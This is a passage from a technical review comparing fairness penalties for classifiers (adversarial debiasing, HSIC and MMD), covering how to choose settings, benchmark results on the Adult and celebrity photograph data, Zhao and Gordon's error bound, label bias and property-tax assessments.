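3. Repeat each setting with several random seeds.
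4. On validation data, discard every setting whose average performance is below the floor. Of the rest, choose the one with the smallest average gap.
5. Measure the chosen model on test data that played no part in these choices.

Shkabrii and colleagues used essentially this rule, with a floor of 95% of the ordinary model's average precision in tasks with two outcomes. Suppose the ordinary model scores 0.80, which puts the floor at 0.76. If weights of 1, 3, 10 and 30 give average precisions of 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.74 and parity gaps of 12, 7, 4 and 1 points, the rule gives a weight of 10. An organisation with a maximum permitted gap can instead choose the best-performing model within that limit.

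The performance measure should be low for a classifier that gives everyone the same score. On the Adult data, such a classifier can be about 75% accurate, but its average precision is only about 25%, the share of people with high incomes.

Without a stated floor, the choice of weight depends on judgement. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained a hate-speech classifier with an adversary weighted at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. They chose 0.5 because, on validation data, it best balanced classification performance against the gap between groups in how well the model's explanations matched human ones. Someone who valued the two differently might have chosen another weight from the same results.

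The number of seeds should depend on how much the results vary. In Shkabrii and colleagues' tests on the Adult data, adversarial debiasing had an average parity gap of 6.1 points with a standard deviation of 5.7 points over five runs. Estimating that average with a standard error of one point would take about 33 runs. The HSIC penalty on the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a single run would be enough. When runs vary widely, the average is a poor guide to any one model, so the model that will be used needs its own test.

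Settings chosen for one model can also be unsuitable for another. Shkabrii and colleagues applied the FairSplit settings chosen for one image network to four others. The parity gap on the celebrity photographs still fell by 38% to 65%, but three of the four networks dropped below 95% of the ordinary model's average precision. In the worst case, average precision fell from 84.0 to 74.7.

### What the software provides

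Three toolkits implement adversarial or MMD penalties. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) offers adversarial debiasing as an older class that runs in a TensorFlow session and a newer one in the style of the scikit-learn library. Both default to an adversary weight of 0.1 and 50 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128.

Fairlearn provides adversarial training for classification and regression. Users can supply their own PyTorch or TensorFlow networks and aim for demographic parity or equalized odds. According to Fairlearn's documentation, version 0.8 set α to 1 and trained for one epoch by default. piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists a later version, 0.14.0, released in June 2026.

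TensorFlow Model Remediation includes MinDiff with an MMD penalty. Its examples set the penalty weight to 1, and the TensorFlow package page describes this weight as a setting to tune. The library also offers Counterfactual Logit Pairing, which penalizes changes in a prediction when only a reference to the sensitive attribute changes, such as the gender mentioned in a comment.

Shkabrii and colleagues have published research code for FairSplit and the methods they compared it with, including adversarial debiasing, an HSIC penalty on predictions and MMD-B-Fair. Users can therefore test all three kinds of penalty on the same data.

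## How the methods compare in the same tests

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because researchers prepare the data and build their models differently. Han and colleagues list five papers from 2013 to 2018 whose reported accuracies on the Adult census data range from about 68% to 85%. Two of the five report lower accuracy than the roughly 75% that would come from predicting a low income for everyone. In 2021, Reddy and colleagues ran an early test of several methods under the same conditions, but it covered only adversarial methods, on data such as altered images of handwritten digits.

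### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues presented the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) at ICLR 2024. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 data sets, most of which had two sensitive attributes, and prepared each data set the same way for every method.

The benchmark compared an HSIC penalty on the predictions, adversarial debiasing, Madras and colleagues' adversary on the representation, and two simpler penalties, DiffDP and Prejudice Remover. DiffDP penalizes the difference between the groups' mean scores, and Prejudice Remover penalizes an estimate of the mutual information between prediction and group. The benchmark tested most methods at 14 or 15 penalty weights. It did not include an MMD penalty, and its adversarial results cover only tabular data.

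HSIC had the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Its lead was clearest on tabular data, while on photographs both its fairness and its accuracy were relatively worse. The results of adversarial debiasing were scattered and did not form a curve, and raising its penalty weight did not reliably reduce the gap, although doing so worked for most other methods. However, the fairness measures of Madras and colleagues' adversary varied less during training than those of any other fairness method.

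Han and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing using gradient reversal with a fixed weight, without the projection or the rising weight that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The scatter in its results therefore shows how the method behaves without those safeguards, and an adversary with a carefully scheduled weight might do better.

Fairness generally varied more between runs than accuracy did. On the German credit data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, ordinary classifiers had an accuracy of 75.4% (standard deviation 2.0 points) and a parity gap of 7.4 points (standard deviation 4.4 points). Estimating that gap as precisely as the accuracy would take almost five times as many runs.

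Han and colleagues also checked how much dependence there was to remove. In 7 of 29 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute, they judged the gap in positive rates between groups too small for a useful test. On a census task about employment, for example, the rates for men and women differed by only 0.6 percentage points. In 3 other combinations, the gap was larger but varied widely.

The pooled results are noisy because the summary charts divide each method's gap by the ordinary classifier's gap on the same data, and they include tabular data sets where the ordinary gap is almost zero. On the mobility task, where the ordinary gap between men and women was 0.18 points, a chance increase of 0.2 points would more than double the ratio. This noise affects every method, so it cannot by itself explain why adversarial debiasing did worse than HSIC.

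In the benchmark's text test, models classified online comments as toxic or not. The test included HSIC, DiffDP and Prejudice Remover, but not adversarial debiasing. Changing the penalty weight had no clear effect on the parity gap, although it affected the ratio of the groups' positive rates. This is weak evidence about text in general, because the gaps under ordinary training were only 8.2 points for gender and 4.6 for race, and both varied considerably between runs.

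### A comparison with a floor on precision

Shkabrii and colleagues built on FFB's code to compare FairSplit with seven older methods. They chose each method's settings by the rule described earlier: the smallest parity gap with at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision. Their comparison adds MMD-B-Fair and three methods that use neither an adversary nor a kernel:

- DiffMCDP penalizes the largest parity gap at any threshold.
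- FairMixup trains on blends of examples from the two groups.
- DRAlign aligns the way the network's intermediate layers contribute to decisions in each group.

These are averages over five runs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Gaps are in percentage points, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Adult: parity gap | Adult: equal opportunity gap | Adult: average precision | Celebrities: parity gap | Celebrities: equal opportunity gap | Celebrities: average precision |
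|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 9.3 | 76.7 | 52.8 ± 0.8 | 36.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.1 ± 5.7 | 21.8 | 72.8 | 45.9 ± 3.4 | 26.0 | 84.9 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 27.8 | 73.0 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 3.3 | 81.3 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 ± 0.8 | 24.7 | 73.1 | 37.1 ± 13.3 | 17.9 | 80.4 |
| DiffMCDP | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 25.8 | 73.6 | 20.4 ± 2.4 | 3.2 | 80.6 |
| Prejudice Remover | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 24.7 | 74.5 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 3.1 | 80.6 |
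| FairMixup | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 32.6 | 72.9 | 37.2 ± 1.1 | 19.5 | 83.1 |
| DRAlign | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 34.2 | 73.6 | 31.7 ± 4.9 | 12.4 | 80.3 |
| FairSplit | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 8.2 | 72.9 | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 2.6 | 80.4 |

HSIC had a smaller parity gap than adversarial debiasing and MMD-B-Fair on both data sets, and its results varied much less on the photographs. But methods without a kernel often matched it. DRAlign and FairMixup had slightly smaller gaps on the Adult data, and DiffMCDP had a smaller gap on the photographs at nearly the same average precision.

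On the photographs, most methods ended close to the average-precision floor of about 80.3, but the chosen adversarial model scored 84.9, slightly above the ordinary model, so its result is not at the same level of precision as the others. It reduced the gap by 7 points without lowering average precision. Higher weights on the adversary must have either pushed average precision below the floor or failed to reduce the gap further, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that the weight gives little control.

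The adversary also did badly when one group was small. In the test with one gender cut to 5% of the training photographs, it reduced the gap only from 54.0 to 52.3 points, while HSIC reduced it to 19.4.

### Why equal opportunity got worse on the Adult data

On the Adult data, HSIC nearly closed the parity gap, but the equal opportunity gap (the difference in true positive rates between groups) rose from 9.3 to 27.8 points. The equal opportunity gap grew with all seven older methods, and apart from one tie, methods with smaller parity gaps had larger equal opportunity gaps.

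The cause is the difference in base rates. About 31% of men and 11% of women in these data have high incomes. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and suppose a model predicts a high income for 110 people in each group. It can recognize at most 110 of the 310 high-earning men, or 35%, but it could recognize every high-earning woman. A model that makes some mistakes might give these results:

| | Men | Women |
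|---|---|---|
| People with high incomes | 310 | 110 |
| Predicted to have high incomes | 110 | 110 |
| Correct predictions among these | 96 | 65 |
| True positive rate | 31% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 5% |

The parity gap is zero, but the true positive rates differ by 28 points and the false positive rates by 3. These numbers are invented, but HSIC's actual gaps were similar, at 27.8 and 3.3 points. More accurate predictions would worsen the conflict between parity and equal true positive rates. If all 110 positive predictions in each group were correct, the true positive rates would be 35% and 100%.

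An ordinary classifier correctly identifies a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. As a penalty brings the two groups' positive rates together, this difference shrinks to zero and then reverses. The turning point follows from the earlier formula for equalized odds, in which the parity gap equals the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates. In Zhang and colleagues' debiased model, the true and false positive rates differed by about one half, so with a base-rate gap of 19.8 points, equal error rates imply a parity gap of about 10 points. A much smaller parity gap requires either unequal error rates or less informative decisions.

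For the celebrity photographs, the base-rate gap is 40.0 points, so the same calculation gives a parity gap of about 20. The ordinary model's parity gap was much larger, at 52.8 points. HSIC, DiffMCDP, Prejudice Remover and FairSplit reduced it to between 18 and 25 points, with equal opportunity gaps of about 3 points. The same penalties thus improved both measures on this data set, but on the other data set they improved one measure while worsening the other.

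A separate use of FFB's code gave the same pattern. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, trained classifiers with several of the benchmark's methods in order to test a post-processing technique on them. On the Adult data with gender as the sensitive attribute, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85 | 16 | 9.6 |
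| Adversary on the representation | 85 | 14 | 1.5 |
| HSIC | 83 | 1.8 | 28 |
| DiffDP | 83 | 0.2 | 33 |
| Prejudice Remover | 83 | 0.1 | 33 |

The adversary barely reduced the parity gap but nearly closed the equal opportunity gap. Someone who cared about equal opportunity would prefer that model, although it looks like the least successful of the four by the parity gap. The two measures also gave conflicting results on data about a bank's marketing calls, with age as the sensitive attribute. DiffDP reduced the parity gap from 11 to 3.4 points, while the equal opportunity gap rose from 3.7 to 26.

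FairSplit seems to escape the conflict on the Adult data, with a parity gap of 1.0 points and an equal opportunity gap of 8.2. Its false positive rates also differ by only about 0.1 points. But those three gaps can all be small only if the decisions carry little information about income. For any classifier,

parity gap = base-rate gap × (men's true positive rate − men's false positive rate) + 0.11 × gap in true positive rates + 0.89 × gap in false positive rates

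where each gap is the men's rate minus the women's, and 0.11 is the base rate of women. The first term on the right can therefore be at most 1.0 + 0.11 × 8.2 + 0.89 × 0.1, or about 2.0 points. Dividing by the base-rate gap of 19.8 points shows that, on average, FairSplit's true positive rate for men is at most about 10 points above its false positive rate. The difference was 54 points for Zhang and colleagues' ordinary classifier.

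The likely reason is that FairSplit's scores cluster below 0.5, so at that threshold it predicts a high income for very few people. This doesn't affect average precision, which depends only on how the scores rank people. Lowering the threshold into the range where the scores cluster would make the decisions more useful but could widen the parity gap again. The result on the photographs doesn't have this weakness.

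### MMD and HSIC in the Cauchy-Schwarz experiments

Of the experiments covered here, only those by Liu and colleagues compare HSIC with an ordinary MMD penalty, applied to the internal representation, on several data sets. The table below shows their five tests on tabular data other than the Adult test with gender. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the parity gap in points, both averaged over ten runs.

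| Data and sensitive attribute | Ordinary training | Difference in means | MMD | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 84.4 / 13.5 | 83.6 / 2.5 | 83.1 / 2.6 | 85.0 / 7.9 |
| COMPAS, gender | 66.9 / 13.2 | 64.2 / 5.8 | 64.8 / 3.1 | 63.2 / 1.8 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0 / 17.2 | 65.0 / 8.7 | 64.4 / 4.4 | 64.5 / 2.2 |
| Census income, gender | 82.0 / 10.3 | 81.3 / 1.0 | 80.9 / 2.5 | 81.4 / 1.5 |
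| Census income, race | 81.2 / 10.1 | 81.3 / 0.6 | 80.2 / 1.5 | 81.4 / 1.0 |

HSIC was both more accurate and closer to parity than MMD in three of the five tests, and MMD was never better on both measures. However, the differences in accuracy on COMPAS were well within the variation between runs. On the Adult data with groups defined by race, HSIC was more accurate but removed much less of the gap, so the two results may simply reflect different choices of penalty weight.

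The simple penalty on the difference in means beat MMD on both measures in the Adult test and both census income tests, but it left larger gaps on COMPAS. In most of these tests, the difference in means seems to have accounted for most of the parity gap at the usual threshold.

The penalties' effect on equal opportunity varied between tests. On the Adult data with race, where the base-rate gap is smaller than with gender, MMD reduced the equal opportunity gap from 9.3 to 3.3 points and HSIC reduced it to 2.1. Both penalties also reduced it on COMPAS. In the census income test with gender, each penalty increased it from 2.1 to about 5 points.

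The paper's discussion puts MMD's parity gap at more than 14 points in what appears to be the COMPAS test with gender, but its results table lists 3.1.

### How much weight the rankings can bear

The best-supported ranking places HSIC above adversarial debiasing for demographic parity on tabular data with two groups. Both FFB, whose designers were not promoting their own method, and Shkabrii and colleagues, who tested HSIC as a competitor to theirs, found this ranking. But the two results are not independent, because Shkabrii and colleagues reused code from FFB, and any weakness in FFB's version of adversarial debiasing may affect both.

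The training schedule may also put an adversary at a disadvantage. After the warm-up, Shkabrii and colleagues applied the fairness penalties for only 100 steps of 128 photographs each, covering at most 12,800 images from a collection of more than 200,000. A kernel penalty is fully effective from the first step, whereas an adversary has to learn to predict group membership while the classifier changes. Longer training might narrow the difference, but neither research team tested this.

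Tuning was also unequal. Shkabrii and colleagues searched each method's own settings, but FairSplit has four loss weights, whereas adversarial debiasing had only one tuned setting. A search over more combinations is more likely to find one with a small gap. The researchers did not report tuning the adversary's size, its learning rate or a schedule for its weight.

Comparisons that use a fixed penalty weight are even less reliable. Cano Córdoba used one weight per method on every data set, which suited the study's purpose but makes the methods hard to rank. With a weight of 100, HSIC nearly closed the gender gap on the Adult data but reduced it only from 16 to 15 points on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation, and in their experiments HSIC reduced the COMPAS gap to 1.8 points.

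Of the three methods, MMD has the least evidence. FFB does not include it, MMD-B-Fair penalizes the power of a statistical test, and Liu and colleagues applied MMD to the representation. None of these comparisons measures how well an ordinary MMD penalty on the scores achieves demographic parity. Because squared MMD and HSIC are proportional when there are two groups, the results for HSIC on the predictions are a better guide to such a penalty than the published MMD results.

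## When removing dependence costs accuracy

Most of the penalties in these comparisons reduced classifiers' accuracy as well as their dependence on group membership. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the drop in accuracy is unavoidable when the true label depends on the group, because predictions that don't depend on the group must then be wrong more often. Others think the drop often comes from fixable problems, such as biased labels, weak models or poor training methods.

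*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) credits Menon and Williamson with showing that a classifier can combine maximum accuracy with fairness only if the label and the sensitive attribute are independent. Zhao and Gordon calculated how large the errors must be when the two are dependent.

### A lower bound on the groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

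The first step of the proof concerns a single group. Let p be its base rate and q the share of its members whom the classifier accepts. These two numbers can differ only because of mistakes, since each false positive adds one person to the accepted and each false negative removes one:

q − p = share of false positives − share of false negatives

The group's error rate is the sum of the two shares, so it is at least as large as the difference between them, |p − q|.

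The second step compares the groups. Under demographic parity both have the same acceptance rate q, so if A has the higher base rate,

p_A − p_B = (p_A − q) + (q − p_B) ≤ error rate in A + error rate in B

Suppose the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. A classifier that accepts 45% of each group must be wrong about at least 15% of each. One that accepts 30% of each could be right about everyone in B, but must be wrong about at least 30% of A. In both cases, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

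If the acceptance rates differ, the same argument has an extra term for the parity gap:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ base-rate gap − parity gap

With a parity gap of 0.10, the minimum in the example falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Once the parity gap is as large as the base-rate gap, the bound has no effect.

The bound applies to every training method and every set of inputs, but it weights both groups equally, whatever their size. If group B is 5% of the population and the base-rate gap is 0.30, a classifier could in principle reach parity with an overall error rate of 1.5% by making all its mistakes in group B.

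The bound also applies to representations, with the best possible adversary's score (on Madras and colleagues' scale) replacing the parity gap. If that adversary scores 0.10 on a representation in the example, the error rates of any classifier that uses only the representation add up to at least 0.20. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closer to what an adversary with a cross-entropy loss measures. This version is much weaker. For a representation that is fully independent of the group, the minimum is about 0.03 instead of 0.30.

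### The bound on the Adult data

We can check this using the counts Zhang and colleagues published for the Adult census data, where the base rates of men and women in the test set differ by 19.1 percentage points. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, women | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Error rate, men | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| Sum of error rates | 24.5 | 28.5 |
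| Parity gap | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| Minimum sum for that parity gap | 1.9 | 9.1 |

Under exact parity, the bound requires the errors to sum to at least 19.1 points, and the ordinary model's errors sum to 24.5. The bound alone therefore does not force any loss of accuracy on these data. It allows a classifier with perfect parity and fewer errors than the ordinary model, but it doesn't show that anyone could build one from the available inputs.

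Zhao and Gordon found a similar pattern in their own experiment. They trained a network with three hidden layers on a slightly different version of the Adult data, which had a base-rate gap of 19.7 points, and attached an adversary to the last hidden layer. The last column shows their bound calculated for each parity gap.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error (%) | Sum of error rates (points) | Parity gap (points) | Minimum sum (points) |
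|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Reducing the parity gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the gap by only 0.4 points. The minimum sum barely changed between the two weights, so nearly all of the second loss came from the training method and its weight rather than from a mathematical limit.

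### Where an unavoidable loss comes from

A classifier can lose accuracy even when the bound has no effect. If the scores of the eight loan applicants are their true probabilities of repaying, accepting an applicant with score p is correct with probability p, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p. The most accurate rule therefore accepts everyone above 0.5, and reversing any one of its decisions lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|.

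At a threshold of 0.5, the expected number of correct decisions is 3.0 in each group, or 6.0 out of 8. To accept two people from each group, the lender must reject the applicant in A whose probability is 0.6 and accept the applicant in B whose probability is 0.4. Each reversal lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2.

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Parity gap | Expected accuracy (%) |
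|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone above 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Reverse the decision at 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 72.5 |
| Reverse the decisions at 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 70 |
| Accept three from each group | 3 | 3 | 0 | 65 |

The base rates implied by these probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the base-rate gap is 0.30. The ordinary rule's parity gap is larger, at 0.50, so the bound allows some reduction in the parity gap without any loss of accuracy. The first reversal still lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, because the bound describes what someone who knew the true labels could achieve, and the lender knows only the probabilities.

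The loss of accuracy depends on how uncertain the reversed decisions were. If the two applicants had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, parity would lower accuracy by only half a point. Suppose a large population is spread evenly over the probabilities near the threshold. Moving the thresholds twice as far then reverses twice as many decisions, and the average reversal lowers accuracy by twice as much. Closing the whole gap therefore reduces accuracy by about four times as much as closing half of it.

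The accuracy loss is largest when the labels are easy to predict. If every probability is 0 or 1, reversing a prediction always makes a correct one wrong. With two equal groups and base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, parity reduces accuracy from 100% to at most 85%, which matches Zhao and Gordon's bound.

When base rates differ, however, enforcing parity doesn't always reduce accuracy, so Menon and Williamson's condition, as summarized above, is too strong for decisions at a single threshold. If everyone in A has an 80% chance of repaying and everyone in B has a 60% chance, the most accurate rule accepts everyone and satisfies parity. Parity also holds when positive labels are so rare that the most accurate rule predicts a negative label for everyone. These classifiers are of little use for choosing between people, though.

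### Why equalized odds leaves room for a perfect classifier

As Hardt and colleagues noted, a perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, whereas demographic parity rules it out whenever the base rates differ.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) used this difference to design a training method in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. They trained two adversaries on the representation, one for people with Y = 0 and one for people with Y = 1. Matching the groups' representations within each true label guarantees equalized odds, but a classifier's parity gap can still be as large as the base-rate gap. When the two gaps are equal, the minimum sum of the groups' error rates is zero.

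Their method also replaces the ordinary error rate with the balanced error rate, defined here as the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. Under equalized odds, each group's error rate is a weighted average of the same two rates, so it can't exceed their sum. Making that sum small keeps errors low in both groups. In tests on two real data sets, the method was more accurate than other ways of learning fair representations when the data were balanced. When the data were imbalanced, it was the only method to equalize the groups' overall error rates, but was less accurate.

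Equalized odds can still lower the accuracy of an imperfect classifier. In a large population with the same mix of probabilities as the eight applicants, a threshold of 0.5 would accept 88% of the people in A who would repay but only 50% of those in B. It would also accept 50% of the people in A who would default, compared with 12% in B. No other rule based on these probabilities is as accurate, so equalizing the rates must lower accuracy. Better inputs would reduce this loss, and perfect inputs would eliminate it. Under demographic parity, better inputs can increase the loss, because the decisions that parity reverses are then more likely to have been correct.

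### Changing only the base-rate gap

Shkabrii and colleagues tested how the cost changes with the base-rate gap. The task was to predict whether a celebrity was smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained on features from CLIP, the image and text model, and kept all settings of FairSplit fixed. They then resampled the photographs to change the base-rate gap without changing the number of photographs, the share of people smiling or the share of each gender. These are averages over five runs:

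| Base-rate gap (points) | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, FairSplit | Average precision, ordinary | Average precision, FairSplit | Precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 6.7 |

The loss of average precision grew from 0.9 points in the first row to 6.7 in the last, which supports the view that part of it is inherent in the data. Some of the increase reflects how much dependence FairSplit removed, since it reduced the parity gap by 3.3 points in the first row and 25.4 in the last. But the loss for each point removed from the parity gap also rose, from about 0.14 points of average precision when the base-rate gap was 15 to 0.26 when it was 45. The first row, at 0.27, doesn't fit this trend, which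 suggests that FairSplit itself slightly lowers average precision even when there is little dependence to remove.

The labels in this task are fairly easy to predict, since the ordinary model's average precision was about 98%. The same base-rate gaps might reduce accuracy less on a task with more uncertain labels. FairSplit never came close to parity at the larger gaps, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost at full parity.

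### Limits set by labels and by data

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) defines two limits on how accurate and fair a classifier can be. The label-space limit is the best combination of accuracy and fairness that a classifier could achieve if it knew every person's true label and group. The data-space limit is the best combination it can learn from the actual inputs, such as photographs.

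No method can achieve combinations of accuracy and fairness beyond the label-space limit. Combinations between the label-space and data-space limits require better or additional data. The rest are achievable with the data at hand, so a method that falls short of the data-space limit has room to improve.

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the limits by training a network to increase its representation's dependence on the true label while reducing its dependence on the group. They measured both with a kernel measure similar to HSIC. They tested the network on recognizing high cheekbones in celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by sex and age, and on census data about employment, with age as the sensitive attribute.

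For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space limit stayed close to 100% accuracy on both data sets however strict the fairness requirement was, as expected from the argument about a perfect classifier. The data-space limit was about 20 points lower when the requirement was loose and about 40 points lower when it was strict. The obstacle to accuracy under equalized odds on these tasks was therefore a lack of information in the inputs. For demographic parity, even a classifier with access to the true labels had to lose some accuracy.

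On a third data set, FairFace, the task was to predict a person's sex from a photograph, with seven racial groups. Sex is distributed similarly in each group, so there was almost no conflict between parity and accuracy. Existing methods still fell short:

| Method or limit | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary on the representation | 92.5 | 6.1 |
| HSIC on the representation | 91.4 | 5.9 |
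| Estimated data-space limit | 94.4 | 3.1 |
| Label-space limit | 100.0 | 3.1 |

Both methods were less accurate and less fair than the estimated data-space limit, so the shortfall seems to come from the methods. Its size is uncertain, because Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted the limits without holding back any photographs for testing, which tends to make the estimates too favourable. But they also point out that their training is not guaranteed to find the best solution, so the true limits could be better than their estimates.

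The study also evaluated more than 900 image models that other organizations had trained on labelled pictures. On FairFace, a few beat the data-space limit, probably because they had learned from many other images. On the celebrity photographs, the more accurate models also tended to have smaller error-rate gaps. Better data can therefore raise accuracy and narrow these gaps, but even the most accurate of these models had parity gaps of more than 20 points.

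### An adversary that improved both measures

In Shkabrii and colleagues' main test on celebrity photographs, adversarial debiasing reduced the parity gap by 7 points while average precision rose by 0.4. Zhao and Gordon proved that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. The base-rate gap here was 40 points, and the ordinary and debiased models both had larger parity gaps, so the bound did not rule out the improvement. FairSplit had a much smaller parity gap of 18.3 points, so its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 21.7 points. Its average precision was 4.1 points lower than the ordinary model's.

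The gain of 0.4 points is no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it is better evidence that accuracy didn't fall than that it rose. The result suggests that the ordinary model exaggerated the difference between men and women and that the adversary removed some of the excess. But a parity gap larger than the base-rate gap doesn't prove exaggeration, since the most accurate rule for the eight applicants also has one.

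Another benchmark shows how much the loss in performance can depend on the method. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared ten fairness methods, including Madras and colleagues' adversary. One task was to predict public health insurance coverage from census data. They measured performance as the chance that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one, which was 81.2% for an ordinary model. They measured disparity as the largest percentage by which any group's average score differed from the overall average.

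With two groups, the adversary scored 80.8% when this disparity had to stay below 3%, but only 65.4% when it had to stay below 1%. Defrance and colleagues report that a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence met all their limits with no loss of performance, so the adversary's drop was avoidable.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

All of these accuracy losses are measured against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased against one group, a fair classifier may look less accurate than it is.

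Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 truly deserve a loan, but past officials wrongly recorded 20 of the deserving people in B as undeserving. The recorded base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly has a parity gap of 0.20, while one that identifies the truly deserving has none:

| Classifier | Parity gap | Accuracy on recorded labels (%) | Accuracy on true labels (%) |
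|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 0.20 | 100 | 90 |
| Identifies the truly deserving | 0 | 90 | 100 |

The second, fairer classifier is 10 percentage points less accurate than the first when scored against the recorded labels, but 10 points more accurate when scored against the true ones. Zhao and Gordon's bound still holds for the recorded labels, because the second classifier's error rates on them, 0% in group A and 20% in group B, add up to exactly the gap in recorded base rates.

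A dependence penalty only requires equal acceptance rates, so training with it won't necessarily produce the second classifier. Suppose the model accepts the 30 people in B with positive records and chooses another 20 at random from the remaining 70. On average, fewer than 6 of those 20 will be deserving, and accuracy on the true labels will fall to about 86%. At least half of the 20 must be deserving for accuracy not to fall, so the penalty helps only if the other inputs show which people the officials misjudged.

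In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick and colleagues tested this idea by adding increasing amounts of bias to their data and measuring accuracy against simulated fair labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* summarizes the results as showing that fairness and accuracy rose together. Wick and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is a false notion when the test labels are as biased as the training labels.

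*How to be fair?* (2024) reports that under selection bias, where the training data are an unrepresentative sample, only a method that also learned from unlabelled data did well. The paper argues that selection bias and label bias should produce different results and need different remedies. Reweighting the training records corrected selection bias but not label bias.

ABCFair provides a rare test on real data with both biased and less biased labels. The data describe 856 students, and the task is to predict whether each will succeed at school. The biased labels are guesses by people who saw some facts about each student, and the less biased labels are the actual outcomes. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, with sex and parents' education as the sensitive attributes.

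The models showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on the guesses, but their accuracy rose with fairness when tested on the actual outcomes. Methods that looked better in the first test did worse in the second, so a ranking based on biased labels can be misleading. However, the data set is small, and the comparison didn't include an HSIC or MMD penalty. The actual outcomes may also reflect some bias, since students do not all get the same support.

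Most data sets have only one set of labels, so choosing between the two readings requires an assumption. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) state theirs in *Don't Throw It Away!* In their example, a university wants to admit students according to their potential, but nobody can observe potential, so it uses grades instead. The researchers assume that potential is distributed equally across groups and that discrimination affects grades. Under these assumptions, the most accurate rule for true potential satisfies demographic parity, and any apparent loss of accuracy comes from using grades as the label.

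They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for every kind of label. Recorded data can't show whether it holds, because unequal grades are consistent with both unequal preparation and unfair grading. The label's intended purpose also matters. If a university wants to predict grades, a real difference in preparation is relevant, even if past injustice caused it. If it wants to measure potential, the same difference introduces error into the label.

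### Better data for property taxes

The largest study to find accuracy and fairness improving together concerns property taxes in the United States. Local officials estimate what each home is worth, and the owner pays tax in proportion. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26 million home sales in counties across the country, using the sale price as the true value.

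Here, an unfair assessment means a regressive one, which taxes cheaper homes at a higher percentage of their real value. Suppose the tax is 1% of the assessed value. A $100,000 home assessed at $120,000 is taxed at 1.2% of its real value, while a $500,000 home assessed at $450,000 is taxed at 0.9%. Such errors are common because officials often know little about each home. A model with few inputs predicts values close to the local average, which are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Better inputs spread out the predictions and reduce both errors.

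Smith and colleagues ran two experiments. The first compared a linear model that used three facts about each home with one that used all the available facts. The second added census data about the neighbourhood to a model based on existing assessments. Only some counties had statistically significant changes in both accuracy and fairness:

| Added data | Counties tested | Significant changes in both | Both improved | One improved, the other worsened |
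|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts about the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

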